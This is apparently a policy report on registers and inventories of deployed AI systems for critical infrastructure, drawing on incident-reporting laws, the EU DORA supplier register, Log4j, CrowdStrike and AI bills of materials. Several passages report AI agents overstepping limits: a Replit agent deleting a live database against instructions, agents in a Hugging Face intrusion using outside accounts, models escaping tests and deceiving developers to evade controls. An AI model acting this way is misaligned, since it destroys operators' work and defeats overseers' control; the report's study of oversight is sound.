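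Nobody needed a register to identify the system, because the research concerned a named model, but a register might have helped officials see what depended on that model before they issued the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cyber and technology sectors. The article is good evidence of how fast a hosted model can become unavailable, but weaker evidence of what would happen to power or water supplies.

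If a vendor had built a control-room assistant for utilities on Fable 5, Anthropic's customer records would have shown the vendor but not the utilities. A register linking each utility to its product and base model would have let an official list the affected utilities within the 90 minutes, check which had not recently rehearsed a fallback, and ask for an exception or more time for them. Phoning every operator would have taken much longer. Some vendors could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that remained available, but only if they had already checked that their products worked with it.

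The OECD incident monitor's entry *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) does not class the episode as an AI incident, because no harm had occurred. This reasoning is about possible misuse of the models, not customers' loss of service. An overseer who used such a database to study how often suppliers withdraw models at short notice would probably undercount the withdrawals.

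In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one. Other customers who had given the agent similar permissions may have been exposed to the same failure. If a utility's programmers had used such a tool, a register of what each system can change would have helped an overseer find them.

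### New duties to report

According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts like these. Several states have passed laws covering developers of the most advanced models, and federal agencies have published voluntary practices.

| Rules | Status | What developers should report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
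| New York's RAISE Act | From the beginning of 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the beginning of 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | In force | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay |
| Practices from three US agencies | Published October 2026 | "Control incidents" and near misses in training and testing | Voluntary |

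California's definition mainly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois will therefore make little difference for such incidents.

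The EU's code of practice for these developers gives them two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a report must include the timeline, the affected parties, the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The American federal practices, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency wrote with CISA, have the broadest definition of an incident. Hoefer explains that a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Events caused mainly by an outside attacker do not count. The visa applications appear to qualify, and the outage at OpenAI on 4 July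 might have too. The White House has also told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, and in October its AI task force assigned a senior defence official to design the process.

These rules and practices apply to developers of advanced models, not to the vendors and utilities that use them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should cover the whole deployment supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) can't observe what goes wrong with it. In its investigation, for example, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where the model's developer would not have seen a malfunction.

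### What incident databases record about the system

Kumar and colleagues compiled the Agent Incident Registry from public disclosures between 2022 and early September 2026. They gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record has a permanent number, a source and a supporting quotation. Their employer sells security products for AI agents, a conflict of interest they acknowledge.

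The registry separately codes three things that news reports often mix together: the AI's role, how the event became public, and whether anyone suffered a real consequence. The AI may have acted, been the target, or given advice that a person acted on. In a few records, researchers merely prompted the system for a response. The registry codes the Replit case as having caused real harm, but not a flaw that researchers demonstrated in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in June 2025, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

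| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

People looking for flaws found about 59% of the recorded problems, nearly all without evidence of harm. A register could be most valuable in such cases, when an overseer knows that a product is faulty and still has time to warn its users. However, the proportions partly reflect who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 75 came from a single research site.

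The registry contains much less information about the systems themselves. Kumar and colleagues list fields for the type of product, its autonomy and capabilities, the target and the vendor, but not for the base model or version. The system's tool access is unknown in all 487 records, and 390 (80%) lack information about whether safeguards worked. They also warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates, because it does not count the systems in use.

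In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) propose a form with 30 fields, mainly for sectors such as telecommunications and energy. They checked two existing databases for 26 of these fields. The AI Incident Database had seven, and AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies, had 18. Neither recorded the version of the application involved.

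Agarwal and Nene's form records the application's name, version, purpose, developer and deployer, along with the incident's severity and cause. An overseer could use these details to match an incident to a register entry, but the form has no field for the base model, host or installer. If a vendor's control-room assistant failed, the vendor would probably be listed as the developer, and the company that made the base model would not appear. The proposed categories of cause are misconfiguration, maintenance errors, security vulnerabilities and human error, so an operator would have no obvious place to record a fault inherited from a supplier's model.

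Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether the same failure in separate deployments of a model counts as one incident or many. The Agent Incident Registry gives each coordinated campaign or advisory a single record, however many victims it has, so an attack on 50 utilities could look the same as an attack on one.

The dates in incident reports can also be ambiguous. The Commission's draft template has fields for when an incident started, ended and was detected, but does not define these events. The "end" might be when the provider fixed the system or when the harm stopped. An overseer who wants to look up which version was running needs to know which of these the reporter meant. Sidhu and colleagues also find no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although tracking them is a normal part of detection in other high-risk fields.

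### Better reports or better registers

These incidents are arguably a reason for governments to improve reporting before they build registers. Companies discovered most of the testing incidents through their own monitoring or investigations, and a register of deployed systems would not have listed the models responsible. Reports can explain causes, whereas a register mostly describes systems that are working normally. Reporting duties can also begin with a few large developers, but a useful register needs accurate entries from many operators. Hoefer adds that collected reports can show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming events rarely lead to harm. GovAI wants governments to require near-miss reports and independent investigations of serious incidents.

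Incident reports depend on the reporter's willingness to write them. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbours" to encourage early and candid reports. A register does not depend on anyone admitting a mistake, although operators may still leave out systems they would rather not discuss.

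Someone reporting an incident can name others at risk only if they know of them. OpenAI could identify four accounts on other services that its agents had used in the Hugging Face intrusion because it had records of what the agents did. A utility that reports a faulty assistant has no such records of the other utilities that bought it. Its report gives the overseer a reason to search the register, which lists the operators to warn.

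When a model escapes from a test, faster detection and reporting would help far more than a register. When a product that many utilities use has a fault, an overseer needs both. A register is most useful when the product runs on an open-weight model, because the developer may not have a list of who uses the model.

Reports can also arrive long after the event, as the Philadelphia police found. This is another reason for a register to record when each operator started and stopped using a product.

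## The EU register of technology suppliers to the financial sector

European financial overseers already have a register that shows which firms depend on which technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect on 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms to list their contracts with technology suppliers. National supervisors collect these lists once a year and pass them to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. The authorities' figures imply that the law covers roughly 19,000 firms, so the lists are a good test of whether overseers can map dependencies across a whole sector.

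### The linked tables

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out 15 tables for each firm to fill in. An overseer would mostly need six kinds of information from them.

| Subject | What the firm enters |
|---|---|
| Entity | Each company in the group, with its code, country and type of business |
| Contract | Reference number, start and end dates, notice periods, where the supplier stores data |
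| Supplier | Legal name, code, headquarters country, ultimate parent company |
| Function supported | The business function, whether it is critical, and how many hours the firm allows for restoring it |
| Subcontracting chain | Each company behind the service, its position in the chain, and which company it supplies |
| Substitutability | How hard the supplier is to replace, whether an exit plan exists, the date of the last audit |

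Four keys link the tables: the contract reference number, the codes of the firm and its supplier, the function identifier, and the type of service.

Suppose a bank buys a payment-screening service from a vendor, which runs it in a cloud company's data centre. The bank gives the contract a number and links that number to its payments function. In the subcontracting table, it gives the vendor rank 1 and the cloud company rank 2, and names the vendor as the recipient of the cloud company's service. If the cloud company rents the building, the landlord could appear at rank 3. Each row records one dependency, as in the dependency graphs recommended in reliability theory.

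Firms also grade their reliance on each service that supports a critical function, from "not significant" to "full reliance", which means that an outage would interrupt the function immediately and for a long time. As with Shelby's tiers, firms grade themselves, and they write their own definitions of "low", "medium" and "high" in a separate table, so two banks may mean different things by the same answer. The number of hours allowed for recovery is easier to compare.

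Firms can answer "assessment not performed" for several of these judgements, so an overseer can distinguish a firm that expects little impact from one that has not assessed it.

### Finding a common supplier

Each firm assigns its own contract numbers and function identifiers, so two banks may use "F1" for different functions. Supervisors therefore have to join the firms' lists through the supplier's code.

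Most companies can obtain a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code used worldwide. Supervisors can search every firm's list for a company's code to find all the contracts and subcontracting chains that include it. Within each list, they can use the contract number to look up the functions at risk and the firm's view of how easily it could switch suppliers. For example, supervisors could discover that 40 banks depend on one data centre company, 30 of them only through other vendors.

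The codes avoid much of the confusion over company names that Cen and colleagues met in their automated search. Firms also enter the code of each supplier's ultimate parent, so supervisors can count a group's subsidiaries separately or together.

Suppliers established in the EU may use a different code, the European Unique Identifier, which comes from national business registers. The same company could therefore appear under one code in a German bank's list and another in a French insurer's. The regulation tells firms to give both codes where available, but the field for the second one is optional, so supervisors need a separate way to match the codes. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2025) also corrected the instructions for stating which type of code a firm has used.

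### The 2024 trial

The authorities tested the system with volunteer firms in summer 2024. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs workshop on DORA dry run lessons learnt and data quality* (2024), 1,039 firms submitted registers. The authorities discarded 92 that failed basic technical checks and analysed the other 947. Because many of these covered a whole corporate group, the 947 registers described 3,447 companies. They also listed about 25,000 contracts and about 10,000 suppliers.

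Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 quality checks, but half of the others failed fewer than five, and the failures amounted to about 2.5% of the data points. Missing mandatory data was the most common error, and the most troublesome field was the codes for suppliers and their parent companies. Gaps in these codes do the most harm in an incident, because anyone searching for a supplier's customers will miss a bank whose register lacks that supplier's code. A missing cost figure does little harm.

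Invalid organisation codes were the second most common problem. To the authorities' surprise, firms gave more invalid codes for financial companies than for suppliers.

The volunteers rated 14,768 of their 18,387 functions (80%) as critical. A rating that common would do little to help an overseer identify the worst-affected firms and call them first. The share may be lower in a complete collection, because the volunteers were working on a best-efforts basis and could have started with their most important services.

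The checks tested the form of the answers more than their accuracy. They could detect a nonexistent code, an invalid date or a repeated key, but not a valid code for the wrong company or a contract left out of the register. To find those errors, supervisors would have to compare a sample of registers with the firms' contracts and invoices.

### Two official collections

The first compulsory collection described contracts as of 31 March 2025, and national supervisors had until 30 April to send the data to the European authorities. Since 2026, the data have described contracts as of 31 December, with a deadline of 31 March. Firms that leave mandatory fields empty are now asked to resubmit.

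Some firms may have filled compulsory fields with meaningless entries. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* states that the European Banking Authority would add a review of the data's content in April 2026, after the usual technical checks. Its examples of errors include the parent company code "9999999DUMMY99999999" and a supplier named "not applicable". Compulsory fields can therefore make a register look complete while leaving the same gaps, which are then harder to find. An AI register that accepts "unknown" as a standard answer would at least let an overseer list the operators that need to ask their vendors for the missing information.

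The Commission also weakened the register as evidence by removing a requirement to keep expired contracts. Suppose a bank used a supplier from February to October, and investigators discovered in December that the supplier had been leaking data since spring. The bank's current register would not have to list the supplier, and neither year-end snapshot would include it.

So far, the authorities have mainly used the data to decide which suppliers to supervise directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the process. They started with the contracts in the registers, then assessed each candidate's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers they considered critical could object before the final decision.

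On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities published a list of 19 critical technology suppliers to the financial sector. It includes cloud, data centre and network providers as well as companies that make technology specifically for finance, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* mentions Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. About 30 supervisors began overseeing the listed companies in 2026, and their work includes yearly risk analyses and on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

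Choosing these companies on good evidence would have been very hard without the registers, because a bank knows only its own suppliers. But the list appeared more than seven months after the date its data described. That delay is acceptable for choosing whom to inspect over several years, but far too long for an emergency.

### The incidents of 2025

DORA also requires firms to report major technology incidents. A firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report with the root cause within a month of that.

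The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counted 3,383 major incidents in the first year. It excludes about 15% of notified incidents, which had no final report by February 2026. System failures were the most common type, at 51%, and cybersecurity incidents made up 10%. Firms attributed 29% of the incidents to failures at third parties, which include technology suppliers, other financial firms and infrastructure operators. About a third of the incidents affected more than one country.

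Each affected firm files its own report, so these figures count affected firms rather than separate failures. The authorities say that one failure at a large shared supplier can produce dozens of major incidents. The 29% is therefore the share of the supervisors' caseload that starts outside the reporting firm, not how often suppliers fail. The Agent Incident Registry instead gives a whole campaign one record, and both methods leave out some information.

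The register could show supervisors how many customers a vendor has in the sector, which the incident reports don't. If 30 banks report trouble with a vendor that has 32 customers, the fault is probably in the vendor's service, and the other two banks need a call straight away. If the vendor has 400 customers, the cause is more likely to be something the 30 banks have in common, such as an optional feature or a recent upgrade.

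The two best-known events of 2025 would not have tested the register, because the source of each was soon obvious. On 27 February a faulty storage component stopped TARGET2, the euro area's main system for large payments, for about ten hours. On 28 April a blackout hit Spain and Portugal. The big banks' data centres kept running on generators, but customers lost their internet connections and many card terminals lost power or connectivity. A register of the banks' contracts would not have shown the banks' dependence on their customers' phone networks.

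### Yearly planning or live use

The authorities' documents suggest that the registers are meant for yearly planning. At the 2024 workshop, the authorities said the registers were for firms' own risk management, routine supervision, and choosing critical suppliers. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) credits the incident reports, not the registers, with allowing a faster and more coordinated response.

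The incident report, published in June 2026, describes joint use of the register and incident reports as a future step. According to the authorities, the register "will further support additional analysis" alongside incident reports, and a stronger link between the two will help to identify incidents that begin at critical suppliers. National supervisors may well have consulted their own copies of the register during an outage without announcing it. But supervisors evidently did not yet routinely combine the two sources, even for analysis after the event.

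One obstacle is the age of the data. The European authorities receive data describing 31 December by the following 31 March, so their newest complete set is between three and 15 months old. If a supplier failed in February 2027, the authorities would be working from contracts as they stood at the end of 2025. A bank that became a customer in 2026 would be missing, and some former customers would still be listed.

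Even when the last collection is out of date, a supervisor could use it to identify likely customers of the supplier involved and ask them for their latest entries, since each firm must keep its own register current. It would be better if firms reported changes as they happened, at least for critical functions. China already has a similar rule for algorithm filings.

The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which watches for threats to the whole financial system, describes a framework through which EU authorities share information and coordinate in a major cross-border cyber incident. They could use it to run such a search. In November 2026 the European Central Bank said that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks had begun with third parties, and suggested that more mapping of supply chains could reveal common exposures, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at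 Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*.

### AI models inside other products

If a bank signs a contract with an AI company to use its model, the bank must list the company in its register at rank 1, however minor the use. If the model is instead part of another vendor's product, the AI company is a subcontractor, and the bank must list it only if it "effectively underpins" a service that supports a critical or important function. A subcontractor meets this test if a disruption there would impair the security or continuity of the service.

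If a payment-screening product can't work without a hosted model, the model's developer probably underpins the service and should appear in the register at rank 2. If the vendor can switch to a second model or go back to fixed rules within minutes, the bank could argue that the developer does not underpin the service. If the product only drafts emails for staff, the bank lists the vendor and can leave out the developer.

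This test suits outages better than wrong answers. A model that degrades silently may never interrupt the service, so a bank that considers only continuity could reasonably conclude that the developer doesn't matter. But if the model had a flaw, supervisors would want to find every bank that relied on its answers.

Open-weight models are more likely to be missing from the register, although they are the models for which a register would be most useful. A vendor can download one and run it on its own servers without a contract with the developer. The developer then provides no service to the vendor, so there is no subcontractor to list. The same is true of a bank that downloads the model itself.

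Even a complete chain of suppliers would identify companies, not models. The tables have no field for a product, a base model or a version. None of the 19 service types is specific to AI, so one bank might file an AI product under data analysis and another under software. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a search for Anthropic's identification code could at best have found the financial firms that depended on the company, without distinguishing those using Fable 5 from those using Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available.

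Firms may add extra information to their registers in any format. A bank could already record the model and version behind each product, but supervisors could not easily search such notes across thousands of registers. Supervisors would need a standard field, and banks would need vendors to tell them when the model changes.

Many banks may not have this information. The European Systemic Risk Board warned in June 2026 that any financial institution will find it hard to fully understand where and how it uses AI, partly because AI comes through third parties. It also noted that firms depend on a few AI providers, which in turn depend on cloud providers. The subcontracting table can record such a chain if someone tells the bank which companies are in it.

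## Software and equipment inventories in cyber emergencies

European financial supervisors update their central data on technology suppliers once a year, but in a cyber emergency an overseer may have only hours to find out who is affected. The difficulty depends heavily on what the supplier knows. In December 2021, nobody had a list of who used a flawed component called Log4j. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike could tell which of its customers' machines had stopped responding after it sent out a faulty update.

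### The search for Log4j

Log4j is free software that logs what other programs are doing. Volunteers maintain it under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other programs. The flaw, nicknamed Log4Shell, let an attacker take control of a computer by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

The main official account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, contacted nearly 80 organisations and individuals. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba had reported the flaw in Log4j privately on 24 November. Apache was still preparing a fix when details appeared on the social network WeChat on 9 December, and it released the fix the next day. One technology company saw a surge in scanning for vulnerable computers less than two hours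 after publication. Within five days, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second.

Apache couldn't warn its users directly, because anyone can download Log4j without identifying themselves. The Board found no comprehensive "customer list" and no list of the products that contained it. Estimates of its spread also differ widely. The Board cites a count of almost 7,000 open-source projects that depended on Log4j, whereas Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili (2026), in *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*, put the number of software projects with Log4j hidden inside them at more than 10 million. The two figures presumably count different things, and a water company couldn't have used either to find out whether it was at risk.

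Organisations could scan their own computers, although common scanners often missed a component buried several layers inside another program. For products they had bought, they depended on the vendors. Many customers therefore had to ask the same vendors whether their products contained the component, and some vendors did not yet know.

CISA started a public list of vulnerable products on 13 December, three days after the fix came out. Security researchers, vendors and the Dutch cyber agency helped to fill it. The list was in effect an emergency register of products containing the component. Defenders with their own inventories could compare them with it, and the Board reported that the list was well received. CISA had no equivalent list of which utilities ran each product.

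One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours, or about 16 people's work for a year, protecting its own networks from the Log4j flaw. That figure covers the whole response, including repairs, so it doesn't measure how much time a better inventory would have saved. The Board found that the organisations that responded most effectively already knew where they used Log4j and had mature processes for managing their equipment and software, but few organisations were in that position.

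Organisations also had to be able to repeat the search, because researchers found further flaws and Apache had issued three more versions to fix them by 28 December. An organisation that had recorded only "Log4j: fixed" on 10 December, without the version number, would have had to check its computers again each time instead of consulting its records.

Israel's cyber agency combined a comprehensive database of equipment and settings with network scans and data from internet providers. Its officials told the Board that they closed the vulnerability relatively quickly, though they credited this mainly to dedicated staff assigned to critical infrastructure. The Board relied on the agency's own account. The case suggests that a central database is useful to an overseer who also has people ready to act on it.

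By July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure. This is weak evidence that little harm occurred, because many organisations did not collect data on attacks and reporting was largely voluntary. The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer, so overseers will probably still need to find them in the 2030s.

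### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's software watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its Windows customers a faulty file of detection rules that made their computers crash repeatedly. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices had failed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and some American emergency call centres lost service.

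CrowdStrike identified its own faulty file within hours, so nobody needed an inventory to find the cause. It could also help customers find the affected machines, since its software normally reports to the company's servers. On 25 July it announced that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online, the kind of figure no supplier could have produced for Log4j.

Overseers had less information about which services had stopped. The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, said it knew of reports of disruption to the 911 emergency number and was working with other agencies to determine the extent. Officials in many places had to rely on operators' calls, public announcements and visible failures such as closed check-in desks. Microsoft's total didn't help, because it counted an advertising screen and an emergency dispatcher's computer equally.

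A register linking each operator's services to its security software would have given overseers a list of control rooms and call centres to contact. That list would have been too long, because the fault affected only Windows computers that ran a recent version of the software and were online during those 78 minutes. CrowdStrike could have identified those computers, but a register with start and end dates could not. The quickest method would have been to get the list of affected customers from CrowdStrike and look up their services in the register.

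An accurate inventory of software versions would not have shown any change on the morning of the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its program, but it sent the file of detection rules separately to everyone. AI providers can make similar changes, such as rewriting a product's instructions or safety filters without changing the base model or version number. A provider's automatic notices to a register should therefore cover any change that could alter the product's behaviour, even if the version number stays the same.

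### What operators should record about control equipment

CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), written with three other US agencies and five foreign ones, is a voluntary guide to listing the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. CISA recommends that operators start with 14 high-priority fields. Seven describe the device itself: its manufacturer, model, operating system, role, location, importance, and the operator's number for it. Five describe its place on the network: its network name, IP address, MAC address, protocols, and open ports. The other two cover its user accounts and how the operator collects its logs.

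The fields suit an operator defending its own network, but an overseer looking for other users of a faulty product needs slightly different ones.

| Field | CISA's priority | What an overseer could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer and model | High | Which operators have a faulty product |
| Role and importance | High | Whom to call first |
| Physical location | High | Which sites need attention |
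| Software or firmware version | Medium | Who has the faulty release |
| Distributor | Medium | Whether affected operators share a supplier |
| Endpoint protection, such as antivirus software | Low | Who might have been hit by an outage like CrowdStrike's |
| Serial number | Low | Who has equipment from a faulty batch |

CISA ranks the software version below the model, which is surprising given how much exposure to Log4Shell depended on versions. One possible reason is effort, since a technician can read the model from a label but may have to connect to the device to find its version. CISA warns that even one high-priority field, open ports, takes a great deal of time to compile. An operator with limited staff could reasonably start with a complete list of models and look up versions when a warning arrives, but an overseer would then have to wait for the versions.

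As with the banks' contract numbers, each operator chooses its own asset numbers, so an overseer would have to match lists by manufacturer and product model. The inventories also have no fields for AI, so a controller with a built-in AI model would be listed under the controller's name, with nothing to show which other controllers run the same AI model.

To keep the inventory accurate, CISA advises operators to walk round the site as well as search the network, to check the inventory against what they find, and to record every device they add or remove, even during an emergency. This advice would apply equally to AI. CISA also recommends mapping which processes depend on which equipment. Its example for water companies rates pumps and chemical dosing systems as high importance and lighting as low importance. The same AI tool would deserve very different treatment in a dosing system than in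 a lighting system.

### What automated discovery adds

People can list only what they know about, and the Dutch audit of government AI showed that they may leave out much of that too. With computers, a network scan can find devices that nobody declared.

US federal civilian agencies have had to run such scans since April 2023 under CISA's binding order *BOD 23-01*. They must search their networks for devices every seven days and start checking those devices for known flaws every 14 days. Within 72 hours of completing a check, they must begin sending the results to a dashboard where CISA's analysts can see the details. CISA said that attacks through SolarWinds, a maker of network software, had shown how little it could see of federal networks.

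Under these rules, a new device could be in use for about 24 days, plus the time the scans take, before its flaws appear on the dashboard. The dashboard's data is still much more current than the yearly supplier data in European finance, and nobody has to fill in a form each time.

CISA can also ask an agency to search for a specific device or flaw. The agency must be able to start within 72 hours and send whatever results it has within seven days. This would help find the last few vulnerable machines, but it is slow for an incident like Log4Shell, when attackers were scanning within hours.

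Scans don't show why a device matters. A scanner may identify a server's operating system, but it can't show that an outage would stop a city's water treatment, or that staff last rehearsed the manual fallback three years ago. Only the operator can supply this information. Some old control equipment can malfunction when actively scanned, so operators may have to monitor its network traffic instead. The federal order allows agencies to use other methods for specialised equipment with CISA's approval.

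The federal order also leaves out software that an outside company runs as an online service, and short-lived software environments called containers. Many AI assistants run in these ways. A utility could search its network records for connections to the servers of well-known AI developers, which would catch some staff who use chatbots without approval. But if a vendor's product calls the base model from the vendor's own servers, the records show only the vendor, and the utility would need the vendor's help to find the model.

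In June 2026, CISA ordered agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to defer lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). The urgency depends on whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and whether the device is publicly exposed (ExecutiveGov, 2026). The first three criteria describe the flaw, but an agency needs an accurate inventory to judge exposure. Overseers could rank AI warnings similarly, using the register's entry on what each tool can change or control.

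### Bills of materials for software

Log4j was a component inside other products, so an inventory of products would not have revealed it. A software bill of materials is meant to solve this problem by listing a product's components. The 2021 US minimum elements for these lists called for the supplier, name and version of each component, any other identifiers, and its dependencies on other components, along with who compiled the list and when. A program can then search thousands of lists for one component.

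Log4Shell was an early test of software bills of materials. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used them, and none reported having found vulnerable copies of Log4j that way. The Board blamed inconsistent descriptions of the fields, missing version numbers, and a lack of tools that could read the lists automatically. The United States had published its minimum elements for these lists only months earlier, so the episode is better evidence of how immature the lists were than of whether the idea can work.

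Governments have since made the requirements more demanding. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to keep their bills of materials up to date throughout a product's life. The two main file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are now international standards. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with agencies from several other countries, replaced the 2021 list of minimum elements. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) advises developers to produce bills of materials and organisations that buy or operate software to request them.

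A product that contains a flawed component isn't necessarily vulnerable. A vendor may have included Log4j but switched off the flawed feature, so customers also need the vendor to state whether the flaw affects its product. Similarly, an AI vendor's filters might block the input that triggers a fault in the base model. When a register shows that a product uses the faulty model, an overseer should ask the vendor whether the fault affects the product, and perhaps test the product with the triggering input.

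### Bills of materials for AI

An ordinary software bill of materials for an AI product might list the code libraries that run the model but omit the model itself. The G7's cybersecurity working group began to address this with *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Germany's cyber agency, BSI, published. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) then issued minimum elements for AI on 12 May 2026 to supplement the general ones. According to OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance*, these fall into seven groups, covering the bill of materials itself, models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls, system-wide properties, and performance measures.

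The G7's elements are voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that they could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. ANSSI, the French cyber agency, expects them to be revised because AI is changing quickly (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that AI and online services may need more than the general elements. A product that combines the two, such as a hosted control-room assistant, may therefore be the hardest to inventory.

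*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed design that links each dataset to the training code that used it, the resulting weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the settings and software that run the finished model. If investigators found that someone had corrupted a dataset, they could follow the links to every system trained on it.

Each item in this design has a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Almost any change to the file produces a different hash, so a utility could check whether its copy of a model is the one the developer released. The developer also signs the record digitally, which makes tampering easier to detect. Safronov and colleagues point out that existing formats such as model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, require readers to trust the developer. They also warn that a verified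 component isn't necessarily secure.

For open-weight models, hashes could largely solve the problem of missing customer lists. An overseer could publish the hash of a faulty model file, and every operator could search its own computers for it. But compressing the model or training it further changes the hash, so the search would miss versions that vendors have modified. Each modified model would need a link to its parent, as in the maps of model ancestry by Hong and colleagues. An operator that uses a hosted model doesn't have the file to hash, so it must rely on the version that the provider reports.

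Even a perfect bill of materials omits some of the most important facts in an incident. It describes what is in a product, and every customer may receive the same document. It doesn't list the customers, the services they run with the product, or their fallbacks. To trace a faulty model to the utilities that depend on it, an overseer would need a product identifier that appears in both the bill of materials and the register entry.

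### How accurate the generated lists are

Developers rarely write bills of materials by hand, since a product can have hundreds of components. Programs generate them by reading the files where developers declare the packages they use, searching the source code, or analysing the finished program. Declared packages are the easiest to find. If a developer has copied Log4j's code into another file instead of declaring it as a package, a program that reads only the declarations will miss it.

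Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) ran four popular software inventory generators on 7,876 open-source projects. All four omitted some components, and their lists for the same projects were inconsistent. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, also cite research in which generators produced different results for the same software. An inventory's contents can therefore depend on which tool the vendor uses.

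Even a modest rate of omission would matter in an emergency. Suppose 24 utilities use a product with a faulty component, and each utility's list has a 10% chance of omitting it. If the omissions are independent, a search of the lists will find 21.6 of the utilities on average and has only about an 8% chance of finding all 24. If every utility received the same list from the vendor, the search will find either all of them or none. An overseer who finds no matches among a vendor's customers should therefore ask the vendor directly before ruling the product out.

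The evidence for AI lists is thinner. Radanliev and colleagues built a tool that records a model's details while it runs, and compared it with manual logging and an ordinary bill of materials. They report that 98.7% of results were reproducible from the records, that 96.2% of the tool's matches between known flaws and components were correct, and that it cut manual work by 63%. But the main trial used one type of small model for predicting cancer outcomes, in a simulated research environment where every file was available. The 96.2% figure also doesn't measure how many flaws the tool missed, which would worry an overseer most.

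Safronov and colleagues compared their design with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks, such as detecting corrupted training data and tracing a flawed library to the models built with it, and judged their own design better on all four. They compared features but did not count how many components each format captured in real products. The study provides little evidence about whether vendors would fill in the extra fields correctly.

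Nobody seems to have checked whether the AI lists for products already installed at utilities name the right model and version. Such a test would be fairly cheap if a few vendors cooperated. It would also show how often vendors have out-of-date information about hosted models.

### Queries on demand or a central copy

Under some of these arrangements, operators would keep their own machine-readable lists and search them when an overseer sends a query. The joint guidance on bills of materials mostly works this way, since it tells buyers to request lists from their suppliers but doesn't require them to send copies to a government.

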